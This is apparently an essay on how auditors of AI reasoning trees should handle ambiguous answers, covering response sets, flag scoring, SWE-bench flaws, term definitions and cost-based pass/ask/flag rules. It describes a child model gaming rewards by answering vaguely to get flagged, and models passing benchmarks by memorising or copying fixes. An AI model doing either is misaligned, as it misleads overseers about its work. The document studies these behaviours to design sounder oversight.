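A rater who may choose only one option has to resolve any ambiguity, and the rating doesn't show how they did so. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects developers' choice of a language model to act as a judge. Developers usually pick the candidate whose ratings agree most with human ratings. If people and models resolve the same ambiguity differently, this method can favour the wrong candidate.

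The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. For a question such as "Is this comment toxic?", a rater can mark "yes", "no" or both. Marking both flags that both ratings are reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the relation between the two formats with a simple model. For the yes-or-no case, let a be the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable and b the share who find both reasonable. Let f be the chance that someone in the second group picks "yes" when forced to choose. Then:

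- share who answer "yes" when forced to choose = a + f × b
- share who consider "yes" reasonable = a + b

The first number doesn't determine the second. In each group below, half of the raters answer "yes" when they have to choose, assuming that those who find both answers reasonable choose at random.

| Only "yes" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | "Yes" when forced to choose | "Yes" is at least reasonable |
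|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 30% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The first group is deeply divided and the last agrees completely, but their forced answers look the same. Collecting more of them wouldn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning its instructions cover what raters should do when several options seem right. A "maybe" option meets this condition if the instructions reserve it for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. PRM800K's neutral label could have met it too if it had one clear definition.

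The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings. Suppose a website removes a comment if at least 60% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable description. It should keep the comment that the first group rated and remove the other two, but it can't use the forced answers to tell them apart.

The experiment covered 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Its final version used nine commercial language models, which rated items repeatedly in both formats. The human ratings came from existing datasets whose raters had to choose one answer. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this assumption over the range they had measured in the models.

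Guerdan and colleagues then selected a judge by each of several measures of agreement with the human ratings, and tested it on two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. They report that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an example from the paper's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth by the standard method.

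The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on the assumption about human raters. The experiment shows how large the loss can become if people settle ambiguities differently from models. The usual loss depends on how people actually settle them, and finding that out would require asking people in both formats. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct a larger set of forced choices almost as well as complete information would. An audit team with years of old pass-or-fail verdicts could correct them by having a small sample rated both ways.

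Response sets may save effort on simple questions, because a rater no longer has to choose between two acceptable answers. With many options, deciding on each one could take longer. Guerdan and colleagues leave this question open.

An auditor who gives both "right" and "wrong" as the response set lets somebody else choose the rule for passing a node later. A charitable user passes the node because the set includes "right", and a strict user fails it because the set includes "wrong". The set doesn't include the reason for either rating. Every node in both trees of primes would get the same pair of ratings, so nobody could use them to tell the correct total from the wrong one. The collected flags could distinguish the totals only because they recorded which reading led to which verdict.

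### What flags do to an error rate

An audit usually has to produce an error rate, and flags make that rate less exact. Suppose an auditor checks 200 nodes, passes 160, fails 10 and flags 30, and that all the passes and fails are correct. The error rate is then between 5% (10 out of 200), if every flagged answer is right on the reading the rest of the task relies on, and 20% (40 out of 200), if every flagged answer is wrong on that reading.

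With n nodes, e errors and u flags, the error rate lies between e/n and (e + u)/n. The width of this range is u/n, the share of flagged nodes.

Dropping the flagged nodes and reporting 10 out of 170, or 5.9%, assumes that flagged answers are wrong about as often as the others. They may well be wrong more often, since a child that can't work out the answer has an incentive to answer vaguely.

Checking more nodes barely helps. If the 200 nodes are a random sample from a much larger tree, a 95% interval for the whole tree runs from about 3% to 26%. With ten times as many nodes and the same proportions, it runs from about 4% to 22%. The larger sample removes most of the sampling error but none of the 15 points that come from the flags.

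Resolving flags is a better use of the time. Suppose a second auditor settles 20 of the 30 flags and finds 4 wrong answers. There are now 14 known errors and 10 open flags, so the error rate in the sample is between 7% and 12%. If the second auditor picked those 20 at random, the results suggest that about a fifth of all the flagged answers are wrong, which puts the error rate at about 8%. That estimate would be unreliable if the auditor had started with the easiest flags.

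Like false alarms, flags add up when a tree must pass at every node. If each node independently has a 15% chance of being flagged, a tree of 20 nodes has only a 4% chance of having no flags. When flags cluster around one unclear word, more trees have none, and a single decision can settle several flags.

An auditor should count defective nodes separately. If a question refers to a missing table, there may be no interpretation that the rest of the task relies on, and so nothing to judge the answer right or wrong against. Treating the node as a possible wrong answer hides what needs repair.

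### Who should pay for a flag

When the verdicts also serve as training rewards, developers have to decide how many points a flag is worth. Suppose the child gains 1 point for a pass, loses 1 point for a fail, and gets f points for a flag. A child that answers plainly and has a probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average. If it can instead word its answer so vaguely that the auditor always flags it, it scores f, which is higher whenever p is below (1 + f)/2.

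| Value of a flag | Vagueness pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0% (it never pays) |

If vagueness carries no penalty, a child scores better by being vague whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. A child that doesn't know shouldn't guess, but a vague answer still looks like an answer, and the parent may build on it. Developers can give 0 points for an explicit "I don't know" and −0.5 for an answer flagged for its own wording, so that the child always scores better by admitting ignorance than by hiding it behind a vague answer.

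Penalizing flags causes trouble when the child isn't responsible for the unclear wording. Suppose an honest child always answers correctly, but one in ten of its questions is so badly worded that the auditor flags the node. If a pass scores 1 and a flag scores −1, the same as a fail, the child averages 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 points. A child that receives only clear questions and gets one in ten wrong also averages 0.8, so training rewards the two equally even though only the second made mistakes. Penalizing a flag as heavily as a fail therefore has the same effect as the strict reading, including its false alarms.

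If a flag names the unclear term, a fairer rule is possible: penalize whoever introduced the term. The parent should be penalized for "costs less", which is in its question, and the child for "rare", which it introduced in its answer, "Delays will be rare". The developers could also let the child return a badly worded question unanswered, or rewrite a flagged answer once without a penalty. As with a reply to a query, the new wording would have to apply wherever the parent relies on the answer.

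The first phase of PRM800K shows what can happen when the rules let doubtful steps through. Labellers chose among several possible next steps, and if none was positive, the solution continued from a neutral one. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. The model wasn't rewarded for neutral steps, so it wasn't producing them as a strategy. A model rewarded for them would have had a reason to produce even more. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

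Auditors can misuse flags too, since flagging a hard node is quicker than working it out. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and they kept adding hidden test questions afterwards. An audit team could test flagging similarly by mixing in some nodes known to be clear and some with a planted double meaning. An auditor who flags both kinds equally often isn't responding to the ambiguity.

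### SWE-bench Verified

Software testing offers a large example of people flagging unclear tasks, and of what they missed. In SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, a model reads a description of a problem and edits the code. OpenAI explains that the edit must then pass two sets of tests, one to check that it solves the problem and another to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The description corresponds to the question, and the tests to the auditor. If the description has two admissible readings and the tests accept only one, a model that chose the other fails.

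In 2024, OpenAI identified three kinds of defect in SWE-bench. Some tests were too specific or unrelated to the described problem, some descriptions were underspecified, and some tasks had faults in the software environment where the tests ran. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. Weights & Biases notes that they rated the severity of each defect on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting the task. The review removed more than two thirds of the tasks, and the remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

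That looks like a thorough screening, and the research institute Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks, or 25 to 50, were flawed.

In February 2026, OpenAI returned to the benchmark with *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. The Decoder, a news site, mistakenly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark.

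Even if all the other tasks were sound, 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The true share could be higher, because the other 362 tasks were not audited this way. Models usually passed those, which is some evidence that the tasks' tests accept correct solutions, but OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A model that has memorized the fix can pass a test that would reject any other correct solution.

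Ambiguity is only part of the problem. In an underspecified task, the description supports several readings and the tests cover one of them. This can be fixed by rewriting the description or accepting more than one result. Many of the flawed tests had a different fault. Some required particular implementation details, and others checked for functions that the description never mentioned. Suppose a description asks for a function that converts dates, and the tests call it by a name that appears nowhere in the text. Every reader understands what the function should do, and a solution that uses any sensible name is correct, so the fault lies in the test that accepts only one name.

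An auditor of a divided task can make the same mistake by failing a clear and correct answer because it doesn't match an expected wording. If the auditor then flags the node as ambiguous, the child will rewrite the answer unnecessarily. The auditor should instead flag the standard it applied. Memorised fixes are a separate problem, because they can make a score meaningless even when the description and the tests are both perfect.

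OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited it too. OpenAI says it used models' attempts and the traces of their failures to find tasks that were probably flawed. This may catch flaws that the earlier human screening missed, since a failed attempt can reveal a reading of the task that no reviewer had thought of. The Decoder reports that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, some too strict, some too vague and some misleading. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI recorded overly strict tests and underspecified prompts as separate categories.

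By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were flawed, those models must have passed more than 70 flawed ones, or at least 10% of the benchmark. A model may have guessed the intended reading or found the answer elsewhere. The firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of changes. A flag on a task is therefore no evidence, by itself, that an answer to it was wrong, and a pass on a flagged task is weak evidence that the answer was right.

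## Requiring definitions before the audit

A query or a flag deals with an ambiguity after the parent has used the answer. The parent and the child can prevent some ambiguities by defining their key terms in advance. Under a rule that requires these definitions, a node isn't ready for audit until it has them, and whoever receives a node with an undefined key term sends it back.

A key term is one whose definition could change the verdict. In "Delays will be rare", "rare" is a key term, but "will" is not. "Delays" may also be one, since the verdict could depend on whether a train that arrives thirty seconds late counts as delayed.

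The parent should define the terms in its question before the child answers, and the child should define any terms it introduces before the auditor samples a node. If the child writes a definition after learning which node the auditor drew, it can choose whichever meaning helps that node pass.

### What a definition has to settle

An adequate definition covers up to six matters:

- Reference: which things the words pick out. "The iceberg" either includes the air inside it or doesn't.
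- Boundaries: where a range ends, or where a vague word stops applying.
- Units: what the numbers measure. The Mars orbiter's thruster file gave pound-seconds to people who expected newton-seconds.
- Time: which moment or period the claim is about. In the "previous dose" study, models made far fewer mistakes when the grader explained what going back meant.
- Scope: what "all", "some" or a bare plural covers. "Trains run every ten minutes" could describe every line all day or one line at rush hour.
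- Standard of proof: how exact and how certain the answer must be.

In the primes example, the question "How many primes are there between 5 and 10?" becomes "How many prime numbers n satisfy 5 < n ≤ 10?" Units and time don't matter, and the standard of proof is an exact count with a list of the primes. The right answer is one prime, 7.

Suppose the parent in the false tree defines its lower range in the same way, as 0 < n ≤ 5. The subanswer "3 primes" passes, and so does the addition, because the ranges meet without overlapping. But the subanswer "2 primes between 5 and 10" fails. Other boundaries can move the failure to another node but can't remove it.

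An auditor who draws one of the three nodes at random still has only a one-in-three chance of drawing the one with the error, but can now fail that node without looking at the others. This works only if the parent's node shows the definitions its children used. If one child wrote 0 ≤ n ≤ 5 and the other wrote 5 ≤ n ≤ 10, both counts pass, and only somebody who sees the two ranges next to the addition will notice that they overlap at n = 5.

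The transit question "Which design costs less?" needs more work, because all six matters are open.

| What to settle | Fixed wording |
|---|---|
| Reference | What the city pays for construction, maintenance and operation |
| Boundaries | A design costs less if its total is at least 5% lower |
| Units | Dollars at 2026 prices |
| Time | From the start of construction to forty years after opening |
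| Scope | Every line, station and depot in the plan |
| Standard of proof | The ranking holds if any one estimate is off by 10% |

A child that reads this can no longer justify answering "Design A" based on the construction price. If it still does, the auditor can fail the answer, and the child is now at fault.

### Four objections

A definition only has to remove ambiguities that could change the verdict, even though a critic can always demand definitions of the words it uses. For example, "at least 5% lower" doesn't specify whether the 5% is a share of the larger total or the smaller one. If Design B is 20% cheaper, both readings give the same result, so the auditor doesn't need a more precise definition.

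People who label text for research have a practical way to find that stopping point. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that at least two experts independently label a sample of, for example, 40 to 50 articles. They then measure how often they agree and discuss the disagreements to find imprecise definitions. An audit team could do the same with fifty nodes. It could also leave out terms that need no definition, as Nair and Anish do by telling their system to ignore proper nouns and the names of technical standards.

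Testing is worthwhile because authors overlook flaws in their own instructions. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in language-processing research, which found that 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw. These include ambiguous definitions but also problems such as unconscious bias, so the share with ambiguous definitions may be much lower.

Some disagreement remains after the test. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines using about 50 pilot samples before five people labelled each item, and the remaining disagreements were mostly in boundary cases. The paper argues that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause, because all five people chose different labels for only about 1% of items. That is weak evidence, since five people picking at random from five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

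Another objection is that short messages have no room for definitions. The debate researchers allowed 250 characters per argument, and the fixed wording in the transit table takes almost 290. Some definitions are short enough to fit, such as "5 < n ≤ 10", which takes ten characters. Longer ones can go in a shared glossary, so that a message only has to name the entry. But the auditor still has to read the entry, so a glossary doesn't help when the exact description is too long for anyone to read, as with the huge intermediate states in the debate researchers' theoretical example. In such cases it is better to ask a snapshot about the one detail that the node depends on.

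A child can also define a term so that its answer becomes trivially true. If it defines delays as "rare" when they affect fewer than half of all trains, its answer passes even if 40% of trains are late. To prevent this, the child should be allowed to define only the terms it introduces, so that it can't redefine the parent's question, and the definition should replace the word wherever the parent uses the answer. "Delays will be rare, so commuters can rely on the timetable" then becomes "Delays will affect fewer than half of all trains, so commuters can rely on the timetable." The substitution exposes the bad inference, and an auditor who draws the parent's node can fail it.

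This remedy moves the error to where an auditor can see it, but an auditor still has to draw the parent's node to catch it. It also doesn't help if the parent reads "rare" in the usual sense without looking at the definition.

The hardest objection to answer is the last one, that precise wording can omit what the parent was meant to find out. A parent comparing how well two designs serve riders might settle on average delay in minutes, because that is easy to define. The design with the lower average delay could still strand one suburb every winter, so every node about average delay could be correct while the top answer is wrong.

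The best reply is to keep the original question next to the defined one and add a line on how the answer will be used. An auditor can then check whether an answer to the defined question would settle the original. That check takes judgement, and the original question is still vague, so definitions can't remove all the ambiguity from a tree, but they can confine it to the nodes where somebody turns a vague question into a precise one.

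### Evidence on explicit criteria

Research on graders partly tests whether definitions reduce disagreement. A grader with written criteria is much like an auditor with written definitions, although most of these studies involve whole texts rather than nodes in a tree. Many measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if graders always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

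The most encouraging result comes from *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026). Three annotators looked for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third, as the researchers tightened the guidelines. Agreement rose most after they added a rule about which content was in scope. But the annotators were also in training, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

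Such improvement may not carry over to a newcomer. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined in the third round, and agreement on whether a text showed stigma fell to 39%, compared with 66% over all rounds. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may simply have been an unusual reader, or the other two may have relied on an understanding from their earlier discussions that the written guidelines didn't capture. An auditor who sees only the text of a node would be in the newcomer's position.

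Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied both what a definition covered and how fully it was explained. They had 354 people in the United States rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, each participant received one of three definitions, in a short or long version. Articles averaged 3.77 for linguistic bias when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The longer versions, which added explanation and examples, affected ratings for only one of the four kinds of bias, and only slightly.

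People who received the same definition still disagreed a lot. Alpha was 0.39 overall, 0.40 with the long definitions and 0.35 with the short ones. It ranged from 0.56 for political bias to 0.11 for gender bias. The question asked for the participant's opinion, so some of this disagreement may be about the articles rather than the wording. The shift between definitions is more troubling for an auditor, because all three are standard meanings of "linguistic bias" and choosing one changes the answer. A parent that lets somebody else write the definition may therefore get a precise answer to a different question from the one it meant to ask.

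Model judges with explicit criteria disagree too. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two models on 2,793 verdicts about whether a research report met a specific criterion, and they agreed on 78.5%. Agreement was lowest on reports from the highest-ranked system, where the verdicts were probably closer calls. Even on the core criteria, the models disagreed on about a fifth of the verdicts.

Simplifying the verdict seems to help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), replacing three grades with "met" or "not met" raised agreement between people and models by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain comes simply from having fewer options, since even two graders who guess would agree more often. The change also removes the middle grade, which an auditor might have used to record doubt.

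In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making criteria more explicit for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how similarly the models and people ranked texts, with 1 meaning identical rankings. When GPT-4o judged the word choice of student essays together with other criteria, the score was 0.439. Judging each criterion separately raised it to 0.452, and adding context and three examples raised it to 0.554. For Llama, the same additions lowered the score from 0.547 to 0.507.

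Splitting a judgement into smaller questions had mixed results. On an instruction-following task, GPT-4o's overall ratings had an agreement score of 0.536 with people's ratings. The score was 0.167 when the model answered a list of specific yes-or-no questions together, and 0.464 when it answered them one at a time. More specific criteria can therefore produce worse agreement, and the result depends heavily on how the judge is given the questions.

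### Agreement on the wrong reading

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, came closest to testing the rule. They had five models from three companies score texts under detailed criteria, and found the clauses the models disagreed on most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those clauses to make them clearer. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. Nobody used human ratings to choose or rewrite the clauses, so the researchers could compare the results with those ratings afterwards.

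On a set of news summaries, the clearer clauses raised agreement among the models (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with human experts went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change that could easily be due to chance. This was measured with the same kind of ranking score that Huynh and colleagues used. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count as an effect under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance. The edits to the medical criteria affected only 15% of the items, so that test was unlikely to show much of an effect.

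Han and Kim explain that disagreement among judges can reveal an unclear clause but not which reading the human raters intended. The rewriting model had to pick one, and the judges then agreed on its choice. In a tree, a developer could likewise have a model define every loose term, see the auditors' verdicts converge, and end up with confident verdicts on a reading that the parent never used. The parent should therefore write or approve the definitions, because they must match how it will use the answer.

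A judge can misapply a definition even after understanding it. One of the medical criteria is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting only of questions broke this rule, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The instructions spelled out each step, but "met" meant that something was absent, which makes the verdict easy to reverse by mistake. A definition that states what a passing answer contains would avoid this.

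### When definitions cost less than queries

Definitions take work at every node, including nodes that nobody will ever audit. Queries take work only at nodes that an auditor draws and finds ambiguous. Suppose a tree has N nodes, an auditor checks a share s of them, and a share a of those are ambiguous. If a definition costs d and a query costs q, then:

- cost of definitions = N × d
- cost of queries = N × s × a × q

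Definitions are cheaper only if d is less than s × a × q. The size of the tree cancels out.

Suppose a tree has 10,000 nodes and a quarter of them are ambiguous, which is about the share that experts found in Nair and Anish's software requirements. Suppose also that a query takes ten minutes and a definition takes one minute.

| Share audited | Queries | Definitions | Definitions are cheaper if each takes less than |
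|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 hours | 167 hours | 3 seconds |
| 20% | 83 hours | 167 hours | 30 seconds |
| 100% | 417 hours | 167 hours | 2.5 minutes |

With these figures, definitions save more human time than they take only if the auditor checks more than 40% of the nodes. A main attraction of auditing single steps is that a small sample can be enough, so by this formula queries are much the better choice on human time alone.

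The comparison changes if a model writes the definitions and a person handles the queries. At a dollar a minute, a ten-minute query costs $10, and with a 2% audit, definitions break even at 5 cents each. A model may well be able to write one for less.

That figure is too generous, though, because it assumes that definitions remove all the ambiguity and that reading them is free. Let r be the cost of reading the definitions at an audited node, and a′ the share of nodes that stay ambiguous anyway. The condition becomes:

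d < s × [(a − a′) × q − r]

If 10% of nodes stay ambiguous and the reading takes half a minute, the break-even falls from 5 cents to 2. If the reading takes more than a minute and a half, definitions cost more than they save in queries, even if a model writes them for free.

The formula also leaves out the reduction in misunderstandings between parent and child, which may be the main benefit. This helps at the 98% of nodes that the auditor never sees. If definitions prevent a misunderstanding at one node in a hundred, and each would have wasted an hour of work, they save 0.6 minutes per node, twelve times what they save on queries in a 2% audit. In the survey interviews, an early explanation made answers much more accurate, which suggests that this benefit is real.

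Defining terms also takes less time per node when the definitions are reused. If fifty nodes share one glossary entry for "cost", a minute spent on the entry comes to about a second per node, which is below the three-second break-even. Definitions can also still be consulted when the developers have kept no snapshot to question.

### Penalty defaults

Contract lawyers have a way to get definitions written only where somebody needs them. When a contract leaves something out, a court fills the gap with a default rule. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) argues that the court should sometimes choose a rule that one party would dislike, called a penalty default, instead of the rule most people would have wanted. A party that knows it will lose by staying silent then has a reason to raise the issue while the contract is still being negotiated.

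Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken shaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect a loss of that kind. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose a lot has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers had to pay for every loss, the miller could stay silent and get the extra protection at the ordinary price.

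Ayres and Gertner also discuss American sales law, under which a court will supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one but won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. Refusing to audit an undefined node works like the rule on quantity, since the writers get nothing until they supply the missing definition.

A milder version would give each common term a default meaning that the writer could replace. The default should be inconvenient for whoever knows more. The parent knows how it will use an answer, so "cost" could mean the price of construction by default, and a parent that needs the forty-year total would have to ask for it. The child knows how often trains will be late, so "rare" could mean fewer than one train in a hundred unless the answer gives another limit.

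This resembles reading against the drafter, but the writer knows the rule in advance and can avoid it by adding a few words. A strict auditor fails the honest primes tree because "between" has several readings. If "between" instead includes both ends by default, the honest author, who means something else, can write "greater than the lower number and at most the higher one", and the tree passes. The author of the false tree can also define the word, but this doesn't help, because no definition makes all three nodes right.

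The time required falls between that of the other two methods. If the default is wrong for one node in ten, writers spend 1,000 minutes on definitions in the 10,000-node tree. Defining terms everywhere would take 10,000 minutes, and queries in a 2% audit would take 500.

A penalty default works only if the writer knows about it and notices when it doesn't fit. Many survey respondents misread a plain question without realising it, and a child that does the same will leave the wrong default in place. The auditor may then mark a correct answer wrong. Developers can list the defaults in the child's instructions, but that only helps with terms on the list.

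The writer must also be better off disclosing a definition than staying silent. A miller might still say nothing if the carrier would charge far more for urgent goods. The legal scholar Barry Adler has argued that penalty defaults produce efficient disclosure in a narrower range of cases than their supporters assumed. Developers would create the same problem if they gave extra scrutiny to every node with a custom definition, because children would learn to leave the definitions out.

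Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a point open because they can't agree on it but still want a binding deal, and any default takes that choice away from them. Similarly, a parent may have a good reason to leave "cost" open if Design B is cheaper on every measure. It should be able to write "on any reasonable measure" and have the auditor check that claim.

Penalty defaults therefore suit common terms that have a short, precise alternative, such as ranges, currencies and dates. They are much less useful for a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg", because its meanings depend on the problem and nobody would have thought to put it on a list.

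## What each choice costs and when it is worth it

A fair comparison of the five responses has to weigh the harm from wrong verdicts as well as the time spent on definitions and queries. Reading charitably takes the auditor no extra time, but someone has to deal later with the errors that get through.

### Four prices and one probability

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong on the relied-on reading, as far as the auditor can judge. The prices are in minutes of somebody's work:

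- M is the price of a missed error. The parent builds on a wrong answer, and somebody later has to find it and redo the work.
- F is the price of a false alarm. The child or a developer reworks an answer that was right.
- q is the price of a query.
- s is the price of a flag. The auditor writes it, and a senior reviewer reads enough of the tree to settle it.

A query doesn't always lead to the right verdict, since the child can report only what it meant. Let u be the chance that a wrong answer still passes after a query, and w the chance that a right answer still fails. To keep the algebra short, suppose the senior reviewer never makes a mistake. The expected costs are then:

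- pass = p × M
- fail = (1 − p) × F
- ask = q + p × u × M + (1 − p) × w × F
- flag = s

The auditor picks the choice with the lowest expected cost. Between passing and failing, passing is better when p × M is less than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is below F/(M + F). Asking is worthwhile only if it beats the better of those two. If replies always settled the matter, with u and w at zero, asking would beat passing when p is above q/M and beat failing when p is below 1 − q/F.

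As a made-up example, suppose a missed error wastes 500 minutes, a false alarm wastes 60, a query takes 10 and a flag takes 30. Suppose also that 10% of wrong answers still pass after a query and 5% of right ones still fail. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, the expected time lost in minutes is 500p for passing it, 60 − 60p for failing it, 13 + 47p for asking and 30 for flagging.

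| Probability that the answer is wrong | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 2.9% | Pass |
| 2.9% to 36% | Ask |
| 36% to 50% | Flag |
| Above 50% | Fail |

The auditor doesn't need to know exactly how likely an answer is to be wrong, because a 5% chance and a 30% chance both lead to a query. Being able to ask also changes which answers pass. Without queries or flags, the auditor would pass any answer with less than a 10.7% chance of being wrong, including the 5% one.

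If a missed error loses 1,000 minutes instead of 500, the auditor passes only below 1.4% and starts flagging at 17.5%, but still fails only above 50%. The auditor queries and flags more often but doesn't fail more often, because the time lost to a flag doesn't depend on M. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, found the same pattern for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. With a larger penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction, the robot asks more often but refuses in the same cases. Derner also uses the condition above, under which the robot asks only if the loss from asking plus the expected loss from mistakes after the reply is lower than the loss from the best immediate action.

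M can also be small. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer, minus the burden of the exchange, exceeds the expected benefit of acting at once. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often calculated that asking would gain nothing. An auditor is in that position if the parent would notice a wrong answer immediately and could replace it in a few minutes.

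### Chow's rule

Without queries, the model reduces to the best rule in pattern recognition for rejecting an input instead of classifying it, which Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, as restated in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess is higher than the loss from rejecting.

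Chow counted every error as equally bad. In the audit, this means setting M and F to 1 and giving a flag a penalty of c. The auditor then passes when p is below c, fails when p is above 1 − c, and flags in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2 and points out that a classifier needs to know only which side of a threshold the probability is on. In that case, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is above 0.5, the auditor should never flag, because the more likely verdict is wrong at most half the time.

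*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's approach to cover errors with unequal losses. In the audit, flagging has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the step is flawed is between s/M and 1 − s/F. With the invented figures, an auditor who can't send queries would flag between 6% and 50%. The range disappears if a flag takes more than about 54 minutes.

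*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a query from a rejection by who decides. An agent that asks for clarification keeps control of the decision, while an agent that defers hands it to somebody else. A query is therefore worthwhile only if the auditor can use the reply. If the auditor knows too little about track capacity to rate the node on any reading, it will have to flag the node anyway, and the query only adds a step.

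Many audit teams would struggle to put a number on the loss from a missed error. Franc and colleagues analyse two versions of the problem that don't need a number for the loss from abstaining. A team can set the highest error rate it will accept among the nodes it rates, and rate as many as it can within that limit. Or it can fix the share of nodes it must rate, and make the error rate among them as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and abstains above a cutoff. So if the senior reviewer has time for 30 flags a week, the auditor should flag the 30 nodes where the best available verdict has the highest expected loss.

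### Where the probability comes from

All of these rules require an estimate of p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The table's range for queries is wide enough that small errors in p are harmless, but an estimate near the 2.9% cutoff can easily fall on the wrong side.

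An auditor's p can be estimated by running the model ten times and counting the verdicts. Derner tried this with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. The ten answers were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the instructions, so the count rarely gave a graded probability. The robot's behaviour depended almost entirely on how much doubt the method added to a unanimous vote. In two of the six set-ups, the fitted amount of doubt was so large that a robot relying on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction.

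Suppose ten runs all call an answer right. A common correction adds one imaginary vote to each side, which puts the chance that the answer is wrong at 1 in 12, or 8%. Adding half a vote to each side gives 4.5%. Both are above the 2.9% threshold for asking, so the auditor would ask about every node, even those where no run finds a problem. With the first correction, it would take 33 unanimous runs to get below the threshold, and those runs wouldn't be independent because they come from the same model.

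To correct this, Derner combined the ten votes with the model's own ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky an instruction was, and fitted the combination on 432 labelled instructions. On new household instructions, this cut the average loss from 0.37 to 0.28, on a scale where a needless question counts as 1 and carrying out an unsafe instruction counts as 20. Stating these penalties in the prompt and letting the model decide gave an average loss of 0.57. In two new kinds of robot work and on another group's test set, the advantage over that prompt was statistically significant for only two of the six set-ups. Derner also chose the method's range of variants after seeing test results, which may make it look better than it is. Still, for an audit that will run for months, getting usable probabilities seems worth the effort of collecting a few hundred nodes with known verdicts.

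### The same audit, five ways

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 nodes, of which 200 are ambiguous, and notices every ambiguity. On the relied-on reading, 20 of the 200 answers are wrong and 180 are right. The comparison leaves out the other 800 nodes because all five responses treat them alike.

The results of the charitable and strict rules follow from their definitions. Each of the 200 nodes is right on some reading and wrong on another, so the charitable auditor passes all of them and the strict auditor fails all of them. The other three responses depend on assumed rates:

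- Asking: 10% of the wrong answers still pass and 5% of the right ones still fail, as before.
- Flagging: the senior reviewer makes no mistakes.
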